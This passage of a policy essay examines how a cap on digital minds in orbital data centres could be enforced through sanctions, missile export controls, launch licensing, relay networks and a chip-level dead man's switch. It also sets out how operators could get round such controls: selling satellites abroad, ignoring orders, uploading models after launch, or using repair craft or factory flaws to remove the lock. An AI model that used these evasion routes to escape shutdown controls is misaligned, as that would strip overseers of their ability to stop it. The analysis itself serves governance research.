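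The Security Council has also become less able to enforce its rules. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had spent 15 years investigating breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. If a population cap relied on the Council, one permanent member could end the inspections in the same way while the ban stayed in force.

### Iran and the return of UN sanctions

Iran launched its first satellite on its own rocket, a 27-kilogram craft, in 2009. The next year, UN Security Council Resolution 1929 forbade Iran any activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons, including launches that used their technology. The 2015 nuclear agreement replaced this ban with a weaker text that "called upon" Iran not to carry out such launches. That request lapsed in October 2023.

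In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the nuclear agreement and triggered its "snapback" procedure, which restores the old sanctions unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. No permanent member can veto their return. The sanctions came back on 28 September, including the ban in Resolution 1929. Iran, Russia and China say the procedure was invalid and that all the restrictions expired in October 2025. The three European governments and the United States therefore consider Iranian launches illegal, but Russia and China, both permanent members of the Council, consider them legal.

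A population cap could use a procedure like snapback. States might lift restrictions on orbital computing for a country that had agreed to inspections, and restore them automatically if it cheated. But a powerful state can ignore sanctions it considers invalid, as the Iranian dispute shows.

Iran has continued its programme. In September 2024 the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, put the 60-kilogram Chamran-1 in orbit. In December 2024 a civilian rocket carried about 300 kilograms, then Iran's heaviest payload. *Iran to launch three satellites from Martyr Soleimani constellation by late March* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports plans for a 24-satellite communications network. Press TV's *Iran space agency says readying Pars 2 satellite, Martyr Soleimani constellation* (2026) adds that the Iranian-built satellite Pars 2 is nearly ready. The head of the space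 agency expects to open a new launch site at Chabahar, on the south-eastern coast, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian Space Agency head announces ongoing development in satellites, data*. Iranian projects often finish later than announced, so these dates may slip.

Iran also buys launches from Russia. In 2022 a Russian Soyuz carried Iran's Khayyam satellite, which weighed about 600 kilograms, twice as much as anything Iran had launched itself. Another Soyuz launched three Iranian satellites in December 2025, three months after the sanctions returned. Resolution 1929 bans Iran from using missile technology and other states from supplying it, but does not clearly forbid those states to launch satellites for Iran. A ban aimed at mind-hosting compute would have to cover the payload as well as the rocket, because otherwise the operator could buy a launch from someone else.

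### How missile controls limit the number of launch states

Few states can reach orbit, partly because other states have tried for decades to stop the spread of missiles. Their main instrument is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Italy and West Germany set up in 1987. It now has 35 members. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) treats OTRAG as an early example of the problem the regime addresses, that a company's civilian rocket may also be a weapon.

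Members of the regime, which is not a treaty, agree on a list of goods, and each applies it through its own export controls. The strictest category covers complete rockets able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with their main stages and engines. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports, whatever the buyer's stated purpose, and never to sell a factory for making them.

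Those thresholds describe a fairly small missile. By the formula above, a 300-kilometre range takes about 1.7 kilometres per second, so practically any rocket that can put a useful satellite in orbit exceeds them. The guidelines say they are not meant to impede national space programmes, but members will usually refuse to sell a country an orbital rocket.

Export controls on rocket technology delayed India by many years but did not stop it. In 1991, India agreed to buy engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet trading company Glavkosmos. The United States imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992. Russia then supplied finished engines without the technology, so India had to develop its own engine, which first flew successfully in January 2014.

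They are less effective against states that accept isolation. When South Korea recovered wreckage from North Korea's 2012 rocket, investigators found foreign electronics, many of them ordinary commercial parts that no missile rule covered. An orbital computer would also need mostly ordinary parts, apart from the chips.

These missile controls would help enforce a population cap by keeping large rockets from new buyers and so keeping the number of launch states low. Governments would maintain them even if they cared nothing about digital minds. But the regime restricts who can own a rocket, so it doesn't stop a member from launching a foreign customer's data centre. The controls may also loosen. In January 2025 the American government changed its policy to let officials consider more exports of space-launch technology to close partners.

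### What outsiders can see of a launch

No state can hide an orbital launch from its rivals. Missile-warning satellites detect the exhaust heat within about a minute of lift-off. Radars then find the newly launched satellite and track it on every pass. North Korea usually tells Japan's coast guard in advance where its rocket stages may fall, partly because secrecy would be pointless.

Preparations are often visible too. The CIA's *Jarmah Missile Launch Site (OTRAG), Jarmah, Libya* (1981) describes how analysts used satellite photographs to follow the construction of the company's Libyan base. They measured its launch tower at 19 metres, recognised equipment from Zaire and counted 16 prefabricated houses and a swimming pool. Companies now sell satellite images good enough for journalists to do similar work.

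The cargo is much harder to examine. After Malligyong-1 reached orbit, North Korea claimed the satellite had photographed the White House, but published no pictures. In February 2024 the Dutch satellite tracker Marco Langbroek noticed that it had raised its orbit, which meant somebody could still control it. South Korea's defence minister said the same month that it was doing no useful work. Outsiders knew exactly where the satellite was but could not tell whether its camera worked. They had learned more from the failed launch of May 2023, because the South Korean navy recovered pieces of that satellite from the sea and experts judged it useless for military reconnaissance.

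Leicht's argument that nobody can hide a data centre in space holds for large ones, because a computer turns almost all its electricity into heat and a satellite can only get rid of heat by radiating it. A flat radiator at about 27 °C gives off roughly 800 watts per square metre, counting both faces. A one-megawatt data centre therefore needs about 1,200 square metres of radiator and an even larger area of solar panels, which a telescope could hardly miss. A 10-kilowatt satellite needs only about 12 square metres of radiator, and many communications satellites use that much power. An observer on the ground could estimate the satellite's power use but could not tell whether the power went to AI chips or to a radio transmitter.

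### How many minds these rockets could carry

The following figures assume 22 kilograms in orbit for each human-speed mind, as worked out earlier from Turyshev's and Carlsmith's estimates.

| Payload | Rocket from | Approximate mass | Whole minds it could host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omid, 2009 | Iran | 27 kg | 1 |
| Kwangmyongsong-3, 2012 | North Korea | 100 kg | 4 |
| Kwangmyongsong-4, 2016 | North Korea | 200 kg | 9 |
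| Malligyong-1, 2023 | North Korea | 300 kg | 13 |
| Chamran-1, 2024 | Iran | 60 kg | 2 |
| Heaviest payload of 2024 | Iran | 300 kg | 13 |

The real numbers would probably be lower, because Turyshev's estimate is for large data centres and small satellites are less efficient. The satellite that carried a single Nvidia H100 weighed 60 kilograms, the same as Chamran-1. At that ratio, a 300-kilogram payload would hold five chips, enough for five minds. How much computing power a mind needs is a far greater uncertainty. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the 300-kilogram satellites could host more than a thousand minds, and at the high end they could not run even one at full speed.

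None of this threatens a cap in the billions. A one-megawatt data centre would weigh about 40 tonnes, so launching it 300 kilograms at a time would take more than 130 successful launches. North Korea has managed three since 1998. Matching the 4 megawatts on one Starship would take more than 500 launches.

Either country, however, could already break a ban on running even one forbidden mind if it obtained a few good chips. A private operator would have less reason to use these rockets. North Korea has lost two out of three, and a customer from almost any other country would violate sanctions by paying for a flight. Hiding only a handful of minds would be cheaper in a basement on Earth, so orbit would appeal mainly to an operator who feared a police raid more than a failed launch.

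### Licence havens and flags of convenience

Operators who want more capacity and less risk would look for a respectable country with easy rules. Leicht expects launch companies to go "jurisdiction-shopping", in some cases to escape the American government. His list of suitable democracies includes Sweden, Scotland and Canada, as well as the countries mentioned earlier. He thinks they would do well to build launch sites, and he sees some benefit in oversight being less concentrated in one country. However, each additional country that hosts a launch site would also have to agree to a population cap.

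In the 1970s Kayser shopped among jurisdictions for more than a launch site. Jeune Afrique reports that OTRAG sent its money and equipment for Zaire through a subsidiary in Liechtenstein. Stern says that Kayser signed for holding companies in Zurich and Panama when he negotiated missile sales to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, in the Saudi case to get round German export law. Small states have also sold access to space. Around 1990 Tonga claimed a set of positions in the geostationary orbit, where communications satellites stay above one point on the Earth, and leased them to foreign companies.

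A satellite is usually compared to a ship on the high seas, which is subject mainly to the law of the country whose flag it flies. The satellite's state of registry similarly keeps jurisdiction over it in a place that belongs to nobody. Many shipowners choose a flag for its low taxes and light regulation, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag but does not define the term.

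Satellite owners have less freedom than shipowners, who can change flags in days. Only a launching state can register a satellite, so a haven would have to take part in the launch by providing the site or buying the flight. It would also need a rocket, and the rocket company's home government may have its own rules. Sea Launch, which began launching rockets from a converted oil platform in the Pacific in 1999, was registered in the Cayman Islands, and its platform flew the Liberian flag. It still needed FAA licences because Boeing was its largest shareholder. A haven can offer freedom only to a company whose home government is equally relaxed or has no control over it.

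Liability also gives countries a reason not to become havens, but its effect is limited. A launching state is liable for damage by its satellites, whereas a country that flags a ship does not normally pay for damage the ship does. A small country would be unwise to accept that risk for a modest fee. In practice, however, payouts have been small. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and settled for half. A haven can also require operators to buy insurance, and liability gives it no reason to care how many minds a satellite hosts.

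Governments have limited the harm from flags of convenience mostly by inspecting ships when they dock. European maritime authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982 and can detain a dangerous ship whatever flag it flies. A data-centre satellite never docks, so countries with a cap would have to act on the ground, against the stations that exchange data with it, the companies that own it and the customers who pay for its computing.

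## Starcloud-1 and what control remains after launch

Governments can influence an orbiting computer only while its owner still needs something from them. Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, needed permission to launch in November 2025 and to use its radio. Neither permission limited what it could compute, and a month after launch it was running one language model and training another.

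### From one chip to 88,000 satellites

Starcloud, a start-up from Redmond, Washington, built the satellite to test the chip in orbit. It flew from Florida on a SpaceX Falcon 9 with other customers' satellites. The company's website says the satellite carried vastly more AI computing power than anyone had put in space before. That may be true of a single satellite, but China's first 12 Three-Body satellites, launched six months earlier, had more computing power in total.

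The FCC handled Starcloud-1's radio links through its experimental programme, according to the file number in Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)* for a later system. The programme covers experiments, product development and market trials. Applicants must submit a plan for limiting debris and a frequency filing for the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use. Neither document has to describe the computer. A launch from Florida also requires a payload review, in which the FAA asks about a satellite's function and composition. The FAA does not have to publish its findings, so it is unclear how much its reviewers knew about the chip.

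SatNOGS's *STARCLOUD-1*, an entry in a public satellite database, describes a mission to identify wildfires and track weather on board, so that results reach the ground sooner. According to Starcloud, the satellite ran a version of Google's Gemini in December 2025 and trained nanoGPT, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in a message Starcloud quotes, identifies the Google model as Gemma. Anyone can download Gemma, so an operator can send it to a satellite without Google's help.

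Nothing suggests that Starcloud broke a rule. It had always meant to test AI in orbit, and that description covers both language models and wildfire detection. But it would also cover a digital mind, and a single H100 may be fast enough to run one at human speed.

Starcloud (2026) applied to the FCC in February for up to 88,000 satellites between 600 and 850 kilometres up, and the agency accepted the application for review on 13 March, according to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026). Leicht puts the planned capacity at 20 gigawatts. That is about 230 kilowatts per satellite, more than 300 times what one H100 draws.

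In August Starcloud raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, more than double its valuation five months earlier (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). Nvidia was among the investors. In *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, Dina (2026) thinks the company's hardest task will be booking launches once the Falcon 9 retires in 2028. A Starcloud prototype is due to travel to lunar orbit that year on a Firefly Aerospace spacecraft (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

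### What can change after approval

Starcloud says in its application that its satellites will be identical in size, mass and communications but "may support a range of different computing hardware". If the FAA approved them as a class, the first satellite and the thousandth might look the same from outside but contain chips several generations apart. A regulator could require a chip list for every batch to deal with this.

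Software is harder to control through launch licensing because it can be uploaded after launch. Forethought suggests launching satellites "empty" and sending up the AI models over an encrypted link, so that nobody who handles the satellite on the ground can steal them. An honest company would therefore have a good reason to present a satellite with no models on board for inspection.

Uploading a mind might not take long. Suppose that a record of a human brain needs 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of roughly 100 trillion synapses. Starlink's laser links carry up to 100 gigabits per second, according to van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. At that speed the upload would take:

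(100 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes × 8 bits) / (100 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Regulators sometimes approve one use of a satellite and withhold another. In 2021 the satellite company Astro Digital told the FCC that it hoped to fly a satellite past other objects and photograph them after a first demonstration. The FCC's *Attachment to Grant* (2021) states that the approval did not cover those manoeuvres and that the company would have to apply again. This condition is fairly easy to enforce because radars can detect a satellite that changes its orbit. A change in what a satellite computes may be harder to detect, since a satellite that switches from detecting wildfires to running a mind may stay in the same orbit, draw the same power and give off the same heat.

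A licence for the machine therefore cannot by itself limit the minds that run on it. A licence could also restrict use, but to enforce that the regulator would need evidence from inside the satellite, such as records of which programs ran and for how long. The operator controls the software that would write those records, so a regulator with reason to distrust the operator would want the records to come from a part of the chip that the operator cannot reprogram.

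### What governments can still reach

A government has plenty of influence over a company like Starcloud, which has an office in Redmond, investors who want a return and an application pending at the FCC. Threatening that application might make the company obey a population cap. The government's influence weakens if an operator sells its satellite abroad, no longer needs income from Earth or is willing to ignore orders.

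| Means of control | Satellite sold abroad | No income needed from Earth | Orders ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and police | The new owner answers to another government | Fines still hurt if the owner has assets on Earth | Police can act only against people and property within reach |
| Licences | The buyer may get its own elsewhere | Losing one costs little | The computer keeps running without one |
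| Ground stations and relay networks | The buyer can use foreign ones | The satellite needs little contact | Officials can still close those at home |
| Customers | The buyer can serve countries without a cap | There are none to lose | Officials can forbid others to pay |
| Future launches | The buyer can try foreign rockets | The fleet still needs replacements | Launch states can still refuse |

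If the satellite is sold to a foreign company, the state of registry keeps jurisdiction over it, but its officials would be giving orders to a company abroad. American export law would restrict a sale to a Chinese buyer but do little to restrict sales to most others. If the licence required approval for any change of owner, the government could at least object while it still had authority over the seller.

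Income matters less in orbit than on the ground. The operator of a data centre on Earth has to pay for electricity, so the centre cannot run for long without money. Forethought expects the running costs of an orbital data centre to be close to zero, because sunlight is free and nobody maintains the hardware. Companies still have to repay investors and buy replacements. But a rich person who wanted copies of himself to live beyond the reach of any government could pay for everything before launch, and the copies could then live among themselves without serving customers.

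Licences can also restrict what a satellite communicates with. When the FCC approved the orbital mirror Eärendil-1 in July 2026, it allowed transmissions only while the satellite was in view of ground stations on an approved list. Starcloud's planned system would not fit that condition, because it would not normally communicate directly with the ground. It would send data by laser to other companies' satellites, which would relay it to the ground. The application names Starlink, Amazon's network and Kepler among the possible partners.

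A government could therefore order the relay companies to disconnect a satellite, which may be easier than finding every ground station its owner might use. But the order would have to cover every network the satellite can reach, including foreign ones. Leicht doubts that ground stations give lasting influence in an extreme case, because losing one would only temporarily set back an operator with a backup site.

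Cutting the satellite's link to the ground would not stop its computer. A digital mind could go on thinking without a connection, though a chatbot would be useless to its customers. The satellite also would not need frequent instructions from the ground to stay safe. Forethought reports that each Starlink satellite automatically makes about 35 to 40 manoeuvres a year to avoid collisions.

If an operator ignored every order, the government could try force. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a typical target only a few million, and each strike would leave debris that endangers other satellites. Spacecraft that approach a target and disable it up close would create less debris but would be impractical against thousands of satellites. If the minds on board have moral status and nobody has copies of them, destroying the satellite would also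 kill the beings that the cap may exist to protect.

### A shut-off built in before launch

Leicht thinks that a government without a remote shut-off would have to choose between shooting down its own industry's satellites and hoping that the company still respects court orders. He mentions a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, and argues that a law passed after launch would not help if officials could not reach the machines. He therefore wants the shut-off in place before launch, and would even consider a dead man's switch, which stops a computer unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

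For a population cap, a dead man's switch has a clear advantage over a stop command. An operator can block a command by switching off the receiver, but doing the same to a dead man's switch would stop the computer. One version could work like this:

1. Before launch, the manufacturer builds the regulator's public key, a number for checking digital signatures, into every chip.
2. The regulator signs a permit for a certain number of operations and sends it to the satellite.
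3. Each chip checks the signature and counts its operations.
4. When the count reaches the limit, the chip saves its work and stops until a new permit arrives.

A permit that counts operations does not rely on a clock that the operator might reset. A B200 running at full speed for 30 days performs about 5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, this is enough for about 67 days of subjective life, which the operator could give to one fast mind or divide among several slow ones. Such a permit would enforce a cap on total subjective time fairly directly, but it would also apply to every other program on the chip.

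Such a lock would be safer in orbit than on Earth. The owner of a chip on the ground can take it apart and look for a way round the lock, but nobody can open a satellite after launch without sending another spacecraft to it. The launch site is the last place where an inspector can check that the lock is there, so it makes sense to require the lock as a condition of the launch licence. The lock could still have a flaw, perhaps planted in the factory, that an operator could exploit from the ground.

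Starcloud's debris report says the company already plans to include an electronic switch that disconnects a satellite's solar panels, to prevent explosions after its working life. The computers take their power almost directly from those panels, so the switch would stop them too. Starcloud would operate the switch, but a licence could require a second way to trigger it that the operator could not disable.

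The hardest question is who should be able to use the shut-off. Leicht fears that one improvised in a crisis would end up under the control of "an unconstrained executive". He observes that power over AI companies has recently gone to whichever officials happened to have a useful legal tool. The danger is greater with digital minds, because if some of them could vote, a president with sole control of the shut-off could turn off the opposition's supporters.

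Dividing the key among several institutions would help. If *n* institutions each hold a part and a permit needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the computers by refusing to sign. If three of five institutions must sign, for example, three refusals would stop a satellite. Requiring all five signatures would let any one institution shut down the fleet. Dividing the key would do little if one person could dismiss the head of every institution, so some of the signatories might have to be courts or foreign governments, though few countries would welcome a foreign veto over their computers.

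A dead man's switch can also stop minds that have done nothing wrong, for example if an enemy jams the signal or the regulator's own systems fail. Jamming is a realistic threat. Forethought reports that an Iranian campaign in 2026 blocked more than 80% of Starlink's data at its worst, and that SpaceX's countermeasures only partly restored the service. A permit that lasts for months leaves time to fix such a fault, but it also lets a disobedient operator keep computing for months.

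If the chips save each mind before they stop, the shutdown resembles a coma more than a death. The coma cannot last indefinitely, because the satellite will eventually fall and burn up. A government that shut down a satellite to enforce a cap would therefore need to transmit the stored minds to Earth by radio or laser, or at least let the operator do so.

### How fast a fleet shrinks without new launches

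If there is no shut-off, a government can still refuse to launch replacements. Forethought takes its figure of 9% yearly chip loss from a large H100 cluster that Meta ran on Earth. At that rate, the share still working after *t* years is 0.91<sup>*t*</sup>, and half the chips are gone after:

ln 2 / −ln 0.91 ≈ 7.3 years.

Solar panels wear out as well. Forethought assumes that the cheap silicon cells on commercial satellites lose 8% of their output each year, so its designs start with 52% more solar power than the computers need. The losses do not multiply, because dead chips need no electricity:

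| Years without launches | Chips still working | Solar power, as a share of what all the original chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 152% |
| 5 | 62% | 100% |
| 10 | 39% | 66% |
| 15 | 24% | 43% |
| 20 | 15% | 29% |

In this model the panels always supply more power than the remaining chips can use, so the fleet shrinks only as fast as its chips fail. A government that wanted to cut it by 90% would have to wait about 24 years.

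Other parts could fail sooner. Van Berkel puts the design life of satellites in low orbit at about five years, after which they re-enter the atmosphere. The thrusters on Starlink satellites are also rated for five years. If every satellite retired on schedule, a ban on launches would leave no data centres in orbit after about five years.

An operator under a launch ban would probably not keep to that schedule. Forethought plans on five years largely because newer chips do so much more work for the same electricity that replacing old ones pays. An operator who cannot launch new chips has good reason to keep using the old ones. Regulations might require it to bring the satellites down, but an operator that has already exceeded the cap might not comply.

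A satellite can stay in orbit longer at a higher altitude, but its chips may fail sooner. Low satellites need fuel to counter drag from the thin air. Starcloud calculates that a satellite with no working engine would take 16.2 years to fall from 850 kilometres, the top of the company's altitude range. But radiation is much stronger there. Forethought expects chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometres to reach the threshold for radiation damage within one or two years, even behind shielding.

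Better software could fully offset a launch ban's effect on the number of minds the fleet can run, even though total computing would still fall as chips failed. If programmers reduce the operations a mind needs by 9% a year, the fleet can keep running the same number of minds. If they halve the requirement every three years, a fleet with no new launches could run almost twice as many minds after five years as at the start.

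Refusing launches is therefore a poor way to shrink an existing fleet quickly. A steady limit on launches is more effective over the long run, because it caps the size of the fleet an operator can maintain. At 145 Starship flights a year and 7,200 minds per flight, satellites that last five years could host at most about 5.2 million human-speed minds at once. If operators kept every satellite until its chips failed, the total would level off at about 11.6 million. Starcloud's planned 20 gigawatts would weigh about 800,000 tonnes at Turyshev's estimate of 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Replacing a fifth of that each year would take more than 1,000 Starship flights a year, so the company would depend on launch regulators for as long as it wanted to stay that size.

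### Repair in orbit

An operator who could repair satellites in orbit would need fewer launches. Astronauts repaired the Hubble Space Telescope on five Space Shuttle missions between 1993 and 2009, and replaced its main computer on one of them. Robots have done simpler servicing. In 2007 an American military experiment called Orbital Express used a robotic arm to move a battery and a computer from one satellite to another, and also transferred fuel. In 2020 a commercial spacecraft, MEV-1, attached itself to an ageing communications satellite and steered it for about five years.

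The satellites in Orbital Express were built for the exchange, and Hubble was valuable enough to justify a crewed mission. Neither is true of a mass-produced data-centre satellite. Forethought expects repairs to remain impractical for the foreseeable future, and Turyshev assumes that operators will maintain their fleets with software updates and replacement satellites. Starcloud told the FCC that its satellites would not operate close to other spacecraft and that it would seek separate permission for any future system that did. A regulator would therefore be able to review the company's plans before it began repairs.

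Repair would still need new chips from Earth, but each rocket could deliver much more computing power. A complete satellite weighs about 40 kilograms for each kilowatt its processors use. If a replacement processor and its board weigh 2 kilograms per kilowatt, a payload of 300 kilograms, the most that Iran or North Korea has launched, could carry enough processors for nearly 270 human-speed minds instead of 13. A repair craft might also remove the lock that enforces a dead man's switch, so governments would have reason to license repairs as carefully as launches.

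### Building from lunar and asteroid material

The next step would be to make the heavy parts away from Earth. In Turyshev's main case, solar panels, batteries and radiators account for 29 of the roughly 40 kilograms per kilowatt. If operators could make those from lunar or asteroid material, each rocket from Earth could support almost four times as much computing.

Structures are probably the easiest. Astronauts have used a plastic 3D printer on the International Space Station since 2014, and a European machine printed metal parts there in 2024. Both used material from Earth. NASA had planned to print long beams on a free-flying satellite but ended the project in 2023 before it flew. Making beams from local material would first require mining and refining it. Spacecraft brought about 5 grams of asteroid samples back to Earth in 2020 and 120 grams in 2023, far less than a mine would produce.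 An experiment on a NASA rover did make a useful product on Mars, extracting about 120 grams of oxygen from the planet's air between 2021 and 2023.

Solar panels are harder to make because they need purified silicon, and the silicon in lunar soil is chemically bound to oxygen. In 2023 Blue Origin announced that it had made working solar cells from imitation lunar soil in a laboratory on Earth, with silicon more than 99.999% pure. A factory on the Moon would have to do the same with real soil, in a vacuum, through two-week nights, and with few or no people to repair it.

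Chips would probably come last. Their silicon has to be at least ten thousand times purer than Blue Origin's, and a modern chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps that use specialised gases, chemicals and very clean water. Researchers grew thin semiconductor films behind the Space Shuttle in the 1990s, but growing films is only one early step. ASML's newest machine for printing chip patterns weighs about 150 tonnes, a full load for a Starship, and a factory needs many other machines.

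There is also little economic reason to start making chips in space soon. Chips are so light for their value that launching them costs far less than making them, so a company would move solar panel production into space long before chip production. An operator trying to escape launch control would have a different motive, and might accept much worse chips. Old designs use more electricity for the same work, which matters when every solar panel has to be launched from Earth but much less when a lunar factory makes the panels. The first chip factory off Earth could therefore be crude and still end the dependence on launch. Its builders would have to launch its machines from Earth, however, and a regulator reviewing payloads could look for those too.
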